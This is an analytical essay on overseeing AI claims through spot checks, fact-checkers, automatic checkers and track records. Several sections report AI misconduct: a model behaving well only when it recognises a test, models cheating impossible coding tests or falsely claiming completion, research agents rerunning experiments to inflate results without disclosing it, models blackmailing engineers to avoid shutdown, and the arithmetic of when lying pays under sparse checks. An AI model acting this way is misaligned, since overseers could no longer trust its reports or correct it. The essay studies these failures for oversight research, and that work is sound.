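Real outcomes can expose a shared mistake, and they don't have to be available for every claim. Investors often fund an idea years before anyone knows whether it works, because they expect to profit if it does. A developer could imitate this by training some AIs to make forecasts and rewarding another AI for ideas that change those forecasts. If an AI proposes a new explanation for cracks in a bridge, and this changes the forecasts for next year's inspection, the AI could earn its reward at once. The forecasters have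 a reason to ignore an empty idea as long as someone will later score their forecasts against the inspection results.

For distant outcomes, *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes a chain of markets on whether the American economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Today's market pays according to the price of a similar market in about five years, which pays according to the price of the next. Only the market that opens in 2095 pays according to the outcome. Traders in each market have a reason to care about the truth because they expect traders in the next market to care about it.

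If overseers never check claims against real outcomes, a group of AIs could replace the truth with any consistent fiction and earn the same scores. Testing a small share of claims should make such fictions less attractive. How large that share must be depends on how much the tests count toward the scores.

Take the two AIs that agree on 80% of questions, which happens if each is right about 89% of the time and their errors are independent. Suppose both have learned to reverse every answer. The overseer checks a random 1% of the answers and scores those 1 if true and -1 if false, instead of using the peer score. Two honest AIs would then earn slightly more than two that reverse their answers.

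But neither AI gains by becoming honest alone. It would score about 1.55 more on each checked answer, but about 0.83 less on each unchecked one because it would no longer agree with the other AI. It would gain overall only if the overseer checked more than about 35% of the answers or made each check count for more. Each check would have to count about 53 times as much if the overseer kept checking 1% of the answers, and about five times as much if it checked 10%.

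A few checks can therefore be enough if they carry large rewards and penalties and the AI can't predict which answers they will cover. The second condition fails for claims that can never be tested, such as a claim about what would have happened without a price cut. An AI that can recognise such claims could learn to tell the truth about next year's sales and still repeat whatever the other AIs say about the price cut.

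## Whether checkers can tell an unverified claim from a false one

Peer prediction can score a claim without anyone checking it, but most of the other rules require someone to sort claims into supported, refuted and undetermined. They also require readers of the verdicts to understand that "undetermined" doesn't mean "false". If checkers or readers often confuse the two, a rule that seems sound can punish true claims or let false ones through.

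### Agreement between professional fact-checkers

Most of the statements that fact-checkers rate have no answer key, so researchers compare outlets with each other. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. According to *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the sample had 1,178 articles from PolitiFact and 325 from the Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. Both outlets had rated 77 of the statements. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False".

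Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017) quotes a draft of Lim's paper that put overall agreement between the outlets at a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of statements on which two raters agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0.52 means that agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. The draft called this much lower than social scientists normally accept.

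Lee and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used a program to match articles by PolitiFact with articles by Snopes, a website known for investigating rumours, and found 749 matching claims from 2016 to 2022. The ratings were identical for 521 of them, or 69.6%. The researchers then examined the other 228 by hand:

- In 98 cases, Snopes had used a finer scale, with ratings such as "Miscaptioned" or "Scam".
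- In 59 cases, the outlets had focused on different aspects of the claim.
- In 57 cases, the claims were similar but differed in a key fact.
- In 13 cases, Snopes had rated the claim "Unproven" and PolitiFact had rated it "False".
- In one case, the outlets really did contradict each other. They disagreed about whether the politician Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship.

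The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the second study, too, 30% of the ratings differed before Lee and colleagues set aside differences of scale and emphasis, whereas Lim's measure counts differences in rating as disagreement. The claims also differed in kind, since politicians often word their statements ambiguously and internet rumours are usually less ambiguous.

Raw agreement can also be high just because fact-checkers rate most claims false. Two outlets that each rated a random 80% of claims false and the rest true would agree 68% of the time. Kappa corrects for this, but Lee and colleagues don't report it. They also checked only the disagreements by hand. In a test on Lim's data, a quarter of the pairs their program matched were not the same claim, so some of the 521 agreements may be between different claims that both happened to be false.

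Professional fact-checkers therefore seem to rarely reach opposite conclusions, but they disagree quite often about how accurate a claim is. We can infer little about undetermined claims from either finding. "Half True" means that a statement is partly accurate, which a checker can establish even when the evidence is complete.

The 13 claims that Snopes rated "Unproven" and PolitiFact rated "False" are more relevant. One was a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack. Snopes called it unproven on April 9, 2021, and PolitiFact called it false three days later, citing Snopes. Lee and colleagues attribute such differences to timing, which is plausible if new evidence came out in between. But PolitiFact has no rating for undetermined claims, and under its burden-of-proof principle it counts missing evidence against the speaker, so it might have chosen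 "False" on the same evidence. The ratings have to differ whenever PolitiFact rates a claim that Snopes calls unproven, so comparing them can't show how well fact-checkers agree on which claims are undetermined.

### How readers take "lack of evidence"

Even a correct verdict can mislead if readers misunderstand it. Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, tested this on 11,145 young American adults. Each rated one of ten rumours that Snopes listed as unproven, such as the claim that coffee repels mosquitoes or that Marilyn Monroe had an IQ of 168. The scale ran from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true). They then saw a randomly chosen verdict, or none, and rated the rumour again.

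People who saw "Lack of Evidence" gave ratings 0.21 points lower on average than people who saw no verdict (p < 0.001). Their average was close to that of people who saw "Mostly False". "Mixed Evidence" and "Divided Evidence" made no significant difference. "Lack of Evidence" lowered ratings by 0.18 points among liberals, 0.25 among people in the political middle and 0.28 among conservatives, though the difference among liberals could be chance.

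A shift of 0.21 on a scale four points wide is small, but 53% of the participants already thought their rumour was false, so their ratings could not fall much further. If the whole effect came from the 27% who believed it at the start, their ratings fell by about 0.8 points. "Mostly False" had an effect of 0.82 on people who initially believed the rumour, but Park and colleagues don't give the corresponding figure for "Lack of Evidence". Comparing the two would better test whether people treat the verdicts alike.

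Some drop in belief may be reasonable. As the formula for an empty search shows, finding nothing should lower the probability of a claim if a true claim of that kind would have left evidence. For example, one of the rumours was that the singer Ariana Grande would pay for the funerals of people killed in the Manchester bombing, and such an offer would probably have left a trace. A lack of evidence matters less when nobody has studied the claim. Readers make a mistake if, for every kind of claim, they lower their belief as much for a lack of evidence as they would for evidence against the claim.

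People who take "lack of evidence" to mean "false" may also be slow to change their minds when supporting evidence turns up. A "Mostly True" verdict raised ratings by 0.59 among people who had disbelieved a rumour, a smaller change than "Mostly False" produced among people who had believed one.

Participants typically spent about a minute and a half on the survey, and an overseer with more at stake would probably read more carefully. Still, it seems sensible to report what a search covered and how likely it was to find support, instead of just attaching a label.

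### Automatic checkers

Programs now return most of the verdicts on AI-written text, and they also mistake unverified claims for false ones. When Saeed and Razniewski checked their AI-written encyclopedia, they had to instruct the checking model never to mark a claim refuted just because the evidence didn't mention it. In one of the three worked examples they gave it, the claim is that a school opened in 1920, but the evidence mentions only the school's location and art courses, so the right verdict is "insufficient". They write that a checker without this rule would overcount false claims.

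The rule didn't fully solve the problem, so a second program changed refuted verdicts to "insufficient" if their explanations contained phrases like "does not mention". This affected 2.3% of refuted verdicts. A human reviewer then examined 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts, 88% of the "supported" ones and 82% of the "refuted" ones. In a smaller sample based on other websites, agreement on "refuted" verdicts was only 70%. These figures are rough, and the paper's totals don't quite match them. According to the paper, the reviewer agreed with 27 refuted verdicts in the Wikipedia sample but judged only 24 claims in that sample to be refuted.

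When one verdict is much more common than another, a small error rate in the common one can greatly distort the share of the rare one. The checker marked 30.5% of the claims undetermined and 1.2% refuted. If 6% of the undetermined verdicts are wrong, they make up 1.8% of all claims, more than the refuted share. If most of those claims should have been marked refuted, the true refuted share could be more than twice the reported one.

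Other checkers have the opposite problem and rarely return "undetermined". Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and choose between "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information". They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with eight attempts at each claim. The learning signal from "not enough information" claims faded almost to zero, so they multiplied it by 1.5 and the signal for conflicting evidence by 1.2.

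A larger weight makes the model learn more from each success, but it can't help if none of the eight attempts reaches the right verdict. Such claims were also scarce, making up 556 of the 7,483 used in this stage of training. The table compares the finished model with two other systems. GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, used here with web search. ClaimCheck is the system instructed to count a claim as refuted if no credible source supports it, and Wang and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.1. In each cell, the first figure is the share of "not enough information" claims that the system identified, and the second is the share of its "not enough information" verdicts that were right.

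| Test set | GPT-5.4 with search | ClaimCheck | OpenFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (claims from fact-checking sites) | 20%, 47% | 57%, 9% | 11%, 57% |
| ClaimPlus (recent claims) | 37%, 72% | 92%, 18% | 54%, 88% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 6%, 37% | 30%, 41% | 6%, 83% |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 46%, 79% | 64%, 71% | 40%, 83% |

OpenFC had the highest average accuracy of the systems tested, but it missed most of the undetermined claims on three of the four sets. ClaimCheck caught more of them, but on AVeriTeC nine in ten of its "not enough information" verdicts were wrong. ClaimCheck is instructed to treat missing support as refutation, so this result is odd, and it suggests that a checker's written rules are a poor guide to its behaviour.

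Medical experts had judged that 423 of the 750 health claims lacked enough evidence, 202 were supported and 125 were refuted. OpenFC's reported rates imply that it marked about 220 claims as refuted, 80 of them correctly. It missed only about 20 of the supported claims, so at least 120 of its 140 wrong refutations must have been claims that the experts considered undetermined. That is more than a quarter of the undetermined claims. Most of its other errors on undetermined claims were to mark them as supported.

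Some apparent errors may come from flaws in the test. Climate-FEVER's labellers saw five Wikipedia passages per claim, so a system that searches the whole web could find evidence they didn't have. Wang and colleagues excluded the undetermined claims from another test, SciFact, for this reason. The low figures for climate claims are therefore weaker evidence of confusion than those for health claims, where the experts drew on systematic reviews and clinical trials.

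*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) found AI agents even more reluctant to leave a question unsettled. The agents wrote 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and determined the answers in January 2026. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each question, and one running on Claude Opus 4.5 joined in if they disagreed. The agents could also annul a question as having no valid answer. The system annulled five questions and would have annulled none without the Claude agent.

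An expert who checked 100 of the questions by hand concluded that three should have been annulled. A government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources didn't publish the figures for the other two. The system caught one of the three. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 58 of the 1,499 questions (3.9%) needed annulling, with a wide uncertainty range of 17 to 126. They suggest that Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question allowed the source.

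The system was still right on 96 of the 100 questions. But a checker that never annulled anything could have scored almost as well, so overall accuracy shows very little about how a checker handles a rare verdict. The extra agent also couldn't correct wrong answers that the Gemini agents agreed on, because it saw only the questions they disagreed on.

### People who check with an AI's help

People who check an AI's answer often end up too willing to believe it. In the longer of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

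GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions and the freelancers were right on about 74%, so they would have done as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even though some of them were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time.

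The researchers suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's answer. For example, someone might confirm that a court case exists and take this as support for the AI's account of the ruling. If so, research can lead checkers to treat an undetermined claim as supported. This is the opposite of what happened with the "Lack of Evidence" label, probably because the freelancers started from an answer they had reason to trust.

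In the other experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Both experiments used very old models, and a current model's mistakes would probably be harder to spot.

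Google DeepMind has studied how to give people AI help without making them defer to it. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk by the company's Sophie Bridgers, explains why average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose people judge 70% of claims correctly on their own, and an assistant is right about 80 claims out of 100. With its help, people judge 90% of those 80 claims correctly but only 40% of the other 20. Their overall accuracy rises to 80%, but that is no better than the assistant alone, and they do much worse than before on the claims the assistant gets wrong.

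Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several kinds of help with fact-checking. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and their trust was better placed when they saw only the search results and evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that people "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would leave little point in asking them.

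Jain and colleagues also found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. An overseer could do this by accepting the AI's rating when the AI is confident and asking a person to rate the rest. But this depends on the AI being less confident about undetermined claims. A checker like the Gemini agents, which almost never classified a question as unanswerable, might not refer those claims to a person.

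### Which rules each error damages

Sorting errors affect some rules badly and others not at all. The last two rows of the table are rewards used in training.

| Rule | Undetermined claim marked refuted | Refuted claim marked undetermined | Undetermined claim marked supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only supported claims | No effect | No effect | Overseer accepts a claim without support |
| Discount undetermined claims | Belief falls too far | Belief doesn't fall enough | Belief rises too far |
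| Weight by track record | Record looks too poor | Record looks too good | Record looks too good |
| Support-share reward | No effect | No effect | AI earns reward for a claim without support |
| Contradiction-only reward | AI loses reward for a claim that should be free | False claim goes unpunished | No effect |

Confusing undetermined claims with refuted ones harms the contradiction-only reward most. An AI that has removed the 10 refuted claims from the earlier report of 100 should earn the full reward. But if the checker has a 5% chance of marking each of the 30 undetermined claims refuted, there is a 79% chance that it will mark at least one that way, which would reduce an all-or-nothing reward to 0. The AI would then learn to drop undetermined claims, which this reward was meant to prevent. The confusion doesn't affect the support-share reward, which counts both kinds of claim as failures.

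Track records are least reliable when a checker overlooks contradictions. The original report has a record of 60 out of 70, or 86%. If the checker marks five of the ten refuted claims undetermined, the record rises to 60 out of 65, or 92%. If it instead marks six undetermined claims refuted, the record falls to 60 out of 76, or 79%. Training an AI to state its confidence has the same weakness, because the AI learns to predict the checker's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

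The kind of mistake the freelancers made does the most harm to overseers who accept only supported claims. At the original stakes, these overseers lose 0.6 on average for each undetermined claim they wrongly accept. Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict is probably most useful here.

Mistaking "undetermined" for "false" mainly undermines discounting. An undetermined claim that the bridge has a crack should leave the engineer's 5% estimate unchanged, but an engineer who reads the claim as false might lower the estimate to 1% and cancel an inspection. Stating a probability avoids the ambiguous label, and peer prediction needs verdicts only when the overseer tests some of the claims against real outcomes.

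### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies follows the same claims from the evidence through the checker's verdict to the reader's decision. A better experiment would start with claims the researchers know to be true or false, half of each, and the documents that settle them. For a random third of the claims, checkers would get the complete documents. For another third, the researchers would remove every passage that bears on the claim, making "undetermined" the right verdict. For the rest, they would reverse the meaning of the key passage.

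Professional fact-checkers, automatic checkers and people with AI help would judge the claims using only these documents. The results would show how often each group confuses each pair of verdicts and whether checkers fall back on what they already believe. A checker who does so would mark more of the true claims as supported even after the evidence was removed. About 400 claims with the evidence removed would be enough to measure an error rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points.

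Other people would then read the verdicts, estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and decide whether to act on it with real money at stake. Some would see "undetermined", some "lack of evidence", some a probability, and some only a description of the search. If readers of "undetermined" gave lower estimates than people who saw no verdict, the label would be misleading them, because the researchers removed the evidence from true and false claims equally often.

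Removing evidence isn't quite the same as having none to begin with, so the experiment should also include AI forecasts that nobody could check when they were made but that have since proved true or false. Checkers would see only documents from before the outcome, and the researchers would have to use events recent enough that the outcomes aren't in an automatic checker's training data.

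## Whether reliability on checkable claims carries over to uncheckable ones

Even a perfect checker would leave some claims unsettled. To judge those, an overseer usually has to assume that the AI is about as reliable on them as on claims that someone can check. Relying on track records, stated confidence or training on checked answers requires some version of this assumption.

In the report of 100 claims, 86% of the claims that checks settled are true, but only 60% of the others are, so the assumption that both groups are equally reliable is false.

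### How much has to carry over

The two figures don't have to match exactly. At the original stakes, acting on a claim is worthwhile if it is more than 75% likely to be true, so an overseer relying on a record of 86% would still decide correctly if reliability fell by up to about 11 percentage points. It actually falls by 26. If acting on a false claim lost only 0.5, the break-even probability would be 33%, and the same record would lead to the right decision despite the 26-point fall.

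An AI's stated confidence can remain reliable on uncheckable claims even when its accuracy falls. In the example, the AI is less accurate on the 30 undetermined claims than on the others, but its confidence in them averages 60%, which matches the share that are true.

An overseer choosing between two AIs only needs their ranking to carry over. The AI with the better record on checkable claims must also be more reliable on uncheckable ones, even if both are much less reliable there. An overseer training an AI needs the habits it learns to carry over. For example, an AI that learned to admit ignorance on questions with known answers must also admit it where nobody has the answer.

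### Harder claims

Claims are often uncheckable for the same reasons they are hard to get right. A forecast for 2100 or a very long argument is difficult for the AI as well as for the overseer.

Suppose an AI gets 95% of easy claims right and 50% of hard ones. If 79% of the checkable claims are easy but only 22% of the uncheckable ones are, the AI will be right on 86% of the checkable claims and 60% of the uncheckable ones. This gap can arise without any dishonesty by the AI. An overseer who could sort the claims by difficulty could correct for it.

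Some uncheckable claims are no harder for an AI to get right than checkable ones. For example, an overseer might be unable to check a village schoolteacher's name only because they lack the AI's source. Accuracy on checkable claims is more likely to carry over to claims like this than to forecasts.

### Errors that the checker misses

Training against a checker can widen the gap between an AI's reliability on checkable claims and its reliability on uncheckable ones. Suppose that before training, 40 of an AI's 100 claims are false, and the checker catches 30 of these and misses 10. Training then removes 27 of the 30 errors that the checker catches and none of the 10 that it misses. Of the 13 false claims that remain, the checker catches 3 and misses 10.

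The AI has become much more accurate, but its record has become less informative. Before training, the checker found 30 of the AI's 40 errors, so an overseer who relied on it would have missed a quarter of them. It now finds 3 of 13, so the overseer would miss more than three quarters.

The result is worse if the AI learns to replace errors the checker catches with errors the checker misses. If it replaced 9 of the 27 removed errors this way, 22 claims would be false. If it replaced all 27, the AI would be no more accurate than before training. The checker would report three errors in either case.

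### An AI that expects a check

An AI might also be accurate only where it expects somebody to check. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes similar behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests for harmful behaviour, because it had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers weakened the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

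They suppressed this recognition only partly, so the rate might have been even higher if they had suppressed it fully. The tests measured conduct, not the accuracy of factual claims, but a track record compiled from such tests would have misled an overseer just as badly.

Even a heavy penalty can deter an AI from lying only if the lie might be caught. Suppose an AI gains 1 point if it gets away with a false claim and loses 20 if it is caught. It then gains on average from lying only when the chance of being caught is below 1/21, or about 5%. Raising the loss to 100 lowers that limit to about 1%.

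Overseers can look in an AI's written reasoning for signs that it expects to be checked, but this method is becoming less reliable, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

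### Forecasts for the next few years and for 2100

Human forecasters present the same problem, and one tournament offers some evidence on it. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to answer 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions were about the next few years and others about risks by 2100.

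The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Another option seemed to be to give more weight to the 2100 forecasts of whichever side did better on the short-range questions.

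The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost identical accuracy on the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The correlations between individuals' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about various long-run risks were also all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

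Short-run accuracy therefore favoured neither side. Nobody yet knows how accurate the long-run forecasts are, so the result doesn't show that either side is wrong about 2100, or that skill at short-run forecasting is useless for long-run forecasting in general.

The correlations may also be close to zero partly because 38 questions are a poor measure of skill. With 169 people, a 95% confidence interval around a measured correlation of zero runs from about −0.15 to 0.15. If luck explained three quarters of the differences in measured accuracy, the correlation with real skill could be twice as large, up to about 0.3 in either direction.

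The table shows how much the record depends on the subject. For the four AI results, it gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. For the two climate technologies, it gives each group's median forecast.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on the MMLU test | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on the QuALITY test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
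| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kg in 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of CO₂ from the air in 2024 | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

Both groups underestimated AI and overestimated green technology, but the experts came closer on AI and the superforecasters came closer on green technology. Someone deciding whom to trust about AI might look only at the four AI results, which largely reflect one surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. Counted as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts' forecasts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, depending on which result is used. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

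The short-range questions may also have tested a different skill from the one needed to forecast human extinction. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Human extinction would break with every past trend, so a formula that always predicts no change can't help forecast it, however good its record on short-range questions.

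Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are less likely to embarrass them. If so, people also become less careful when they don't expect to be checked. But someone who thinks only much more capable AI will be dangerous would have good reason to make the same pattern of forecasts.

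More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and experts 9%. The 2030 results will show whether accuracy over two or three years predicts accuracy over eight, which would be better evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2100 than anything available now.

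### Undetected errors in safety research

The assumption that reliability carries over matters most when AI helps decide whether other AI is safe. Some researchers hope that each generation of AI agents will do much of the work of testing and aligning the next. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

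An assessment of the next AI has to produce a calibrated probability that it is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the AI in question. Experts can disagree about that judgment, and most of them can be wrong.

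The next premise is that an AI trained on flawed human judgments will make errors that later human reviewers tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models misreport their work, and that this seems to get worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

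These figures suggest that honesty on manageable tasks may not carry over to harder ones. The testers knew the tasks were impossible and could recognise every claim of success as false, so the figures don't show that errors go undetected. Newer models may also behave differently.

Human research contains errors too, so the argument also depends on AI errors being harder to find than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers overlook. An AI may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being examined that it is in a test. AI agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and some of the arguments may be impossible for people to follow. These reasons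 are plausible, but the paper includes few measurements of how AI errors compare with human ones.

Even if every study is sound within its stated uncertainty, people may combine the studies wrongly. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the safety case fails only if all ten are wrong. If their errors are independent, the safety case has a 1 in 10 billion chance of failing. But if the studies share an assumption about how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and invalidates them all, the safety case has at least a 1 in 20 chance of failing. Studies by copies of one AI may share many such assumptions, because the copies have the same training.

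In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these. The last premise is that safety research can't rely on such experiments, because the one that exposes the error could be the release of a dangerous AI. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the agents must do this work reliably the first time. Human feedback can't teach them to do so if the people giving it make the same mistakes.

Researchers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design a new experiment to show whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Researchers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the new experiment. Debate and similar methods are another option,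 but Bowkis and colleagues object that they still leave people with difficult judgments and don't yet have a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share an error.

### Where the argument may not apply

One reply is that much safety research is easier to evaluate than this. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay that predates the paper, observes that a lot of experimental work on alignment looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, but accepts that other kinds may be especially hard to evaluate. The essay therefore gives more reason for optimism about evaluating individual experiments than about the final judgment that an AI is safe.

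A more direct reply is to give AI agents only problems with an objective measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods, and tested them on public benchmarks. The best methods also reduced misbehaviour on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

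This is good evidence that improvements can carry over from one measurement to another. It only partly answers Bowkis and colleagues, because the study deliberately avoids the tasks they worry about. It uses a benchmark, rather than fallible human judgment, to test whether each fix works. Someone still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how a perfect score can mislead. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which summarises the same work, acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

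### Research agents that overstated their results

Agents' reports on open-ended research are already hard to take at face value. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a model. The researchers compared the results with a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen.

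Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. When they struggled to make progress, both models reran almost identical experiments so that random variation would make a useless method look better. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if nothing has changed.

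The models' reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly and for some of its measures, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye are unsure to what extent this was intentional cheating.

They also note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A checker going sentence by sentence might have marked nearly everything "supported", and the models would have earned excellent track records for misleading reports. The researchers discovered the problem because they could read the models' reasoning and knew which experiments had been run. Without those records, the main claim, that the new method worked, would have been much harder to assess.

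The test covered only one invention, and developers have since released stronger models. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but it had probably seen the human method in training. It based its own method on a partial copy of the human one without mentioning it.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that such tasks are narrow. In its two case studies, agents spent six days on the central questions of unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. An overseer who had judged the agents by their engineering would have expected much better research.

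### How far training carries over

Whether good behaviour spreads from training cases to new ones seems to depend heavily on what the training teaches. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

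The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a dataset almost three times as large lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

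They then tried examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on these examples lowered the rate on the original tests as much as the largest dataset had, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

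Training on fictional stories and documents about the constitution helped too. A large set of both cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training with rewards.

Lindsey, writing seven months later, is less optimistic, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts, both from Anthropic, are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues chose to highlight methods that carried over unusually well, while Lindsey describes how such training often goes. An overseer should therefore not assume that a new method will work beyond its training examples, but has some reason to prefer methods that teach an AI the reasons for good behaviour.

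Neither account directly addresses whether an AI tells the truth when nobody can check. The experiments on confidence thresholds come closer. In them, models and filters that did well on some questions did badly on unfamiliar ones, where the same confidence from a model corresponded to a different level of accuracy. The unfamiliar questions also had known answers, so the inability to check answers did not cause the failure.

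Another kind of experiment hides the right answers from the training process. In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weaker model labels the examples used to train a stronger one. The researchers keep the true answers and use them to calculate the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

A weaker model, the teacher, labels the data used to train a stronger model, the student. This imitates an overseer who knows less than the AI. The ceiling is the stronger model's score when it is trained on the true answers instead. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. But an average score can hide where the student improved, and the overseer needs to know how it did on the questions the teacher couldn't answer.

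### Claims that become checkable later

The best test would use claims that nobody can check when the AI makes them but that researchers can check later, such as forecasts, company figures due out next month, the contents of archives that will soon open, and the results of experiments still in progress. Researchers would record these claims and the AI's confidence in them on a fixed date, along with a matching set of claims on the same topics that they could check immediately.

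When the outcomes arrived, overseers would compare the AI's accuracy and calibration on the two sets of claims. If the AI is right on 86% of the claims that were checkable at once, they would need about 210 independent claims of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75% on the other set. They would need more if many claims depended on the same event, as the four AI results in the forecasting tournament did.

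The comparison should include several AIs, to show whether the one with the best record on claims that can be checked at once is also the most accurate on the others. It should also include versions of the same AI from before and after training against a checker. If training raised accuracy by 20 points on the claims checkable at once but by only 2 on the others, it would mostly have reduced errors that the checker could detect.

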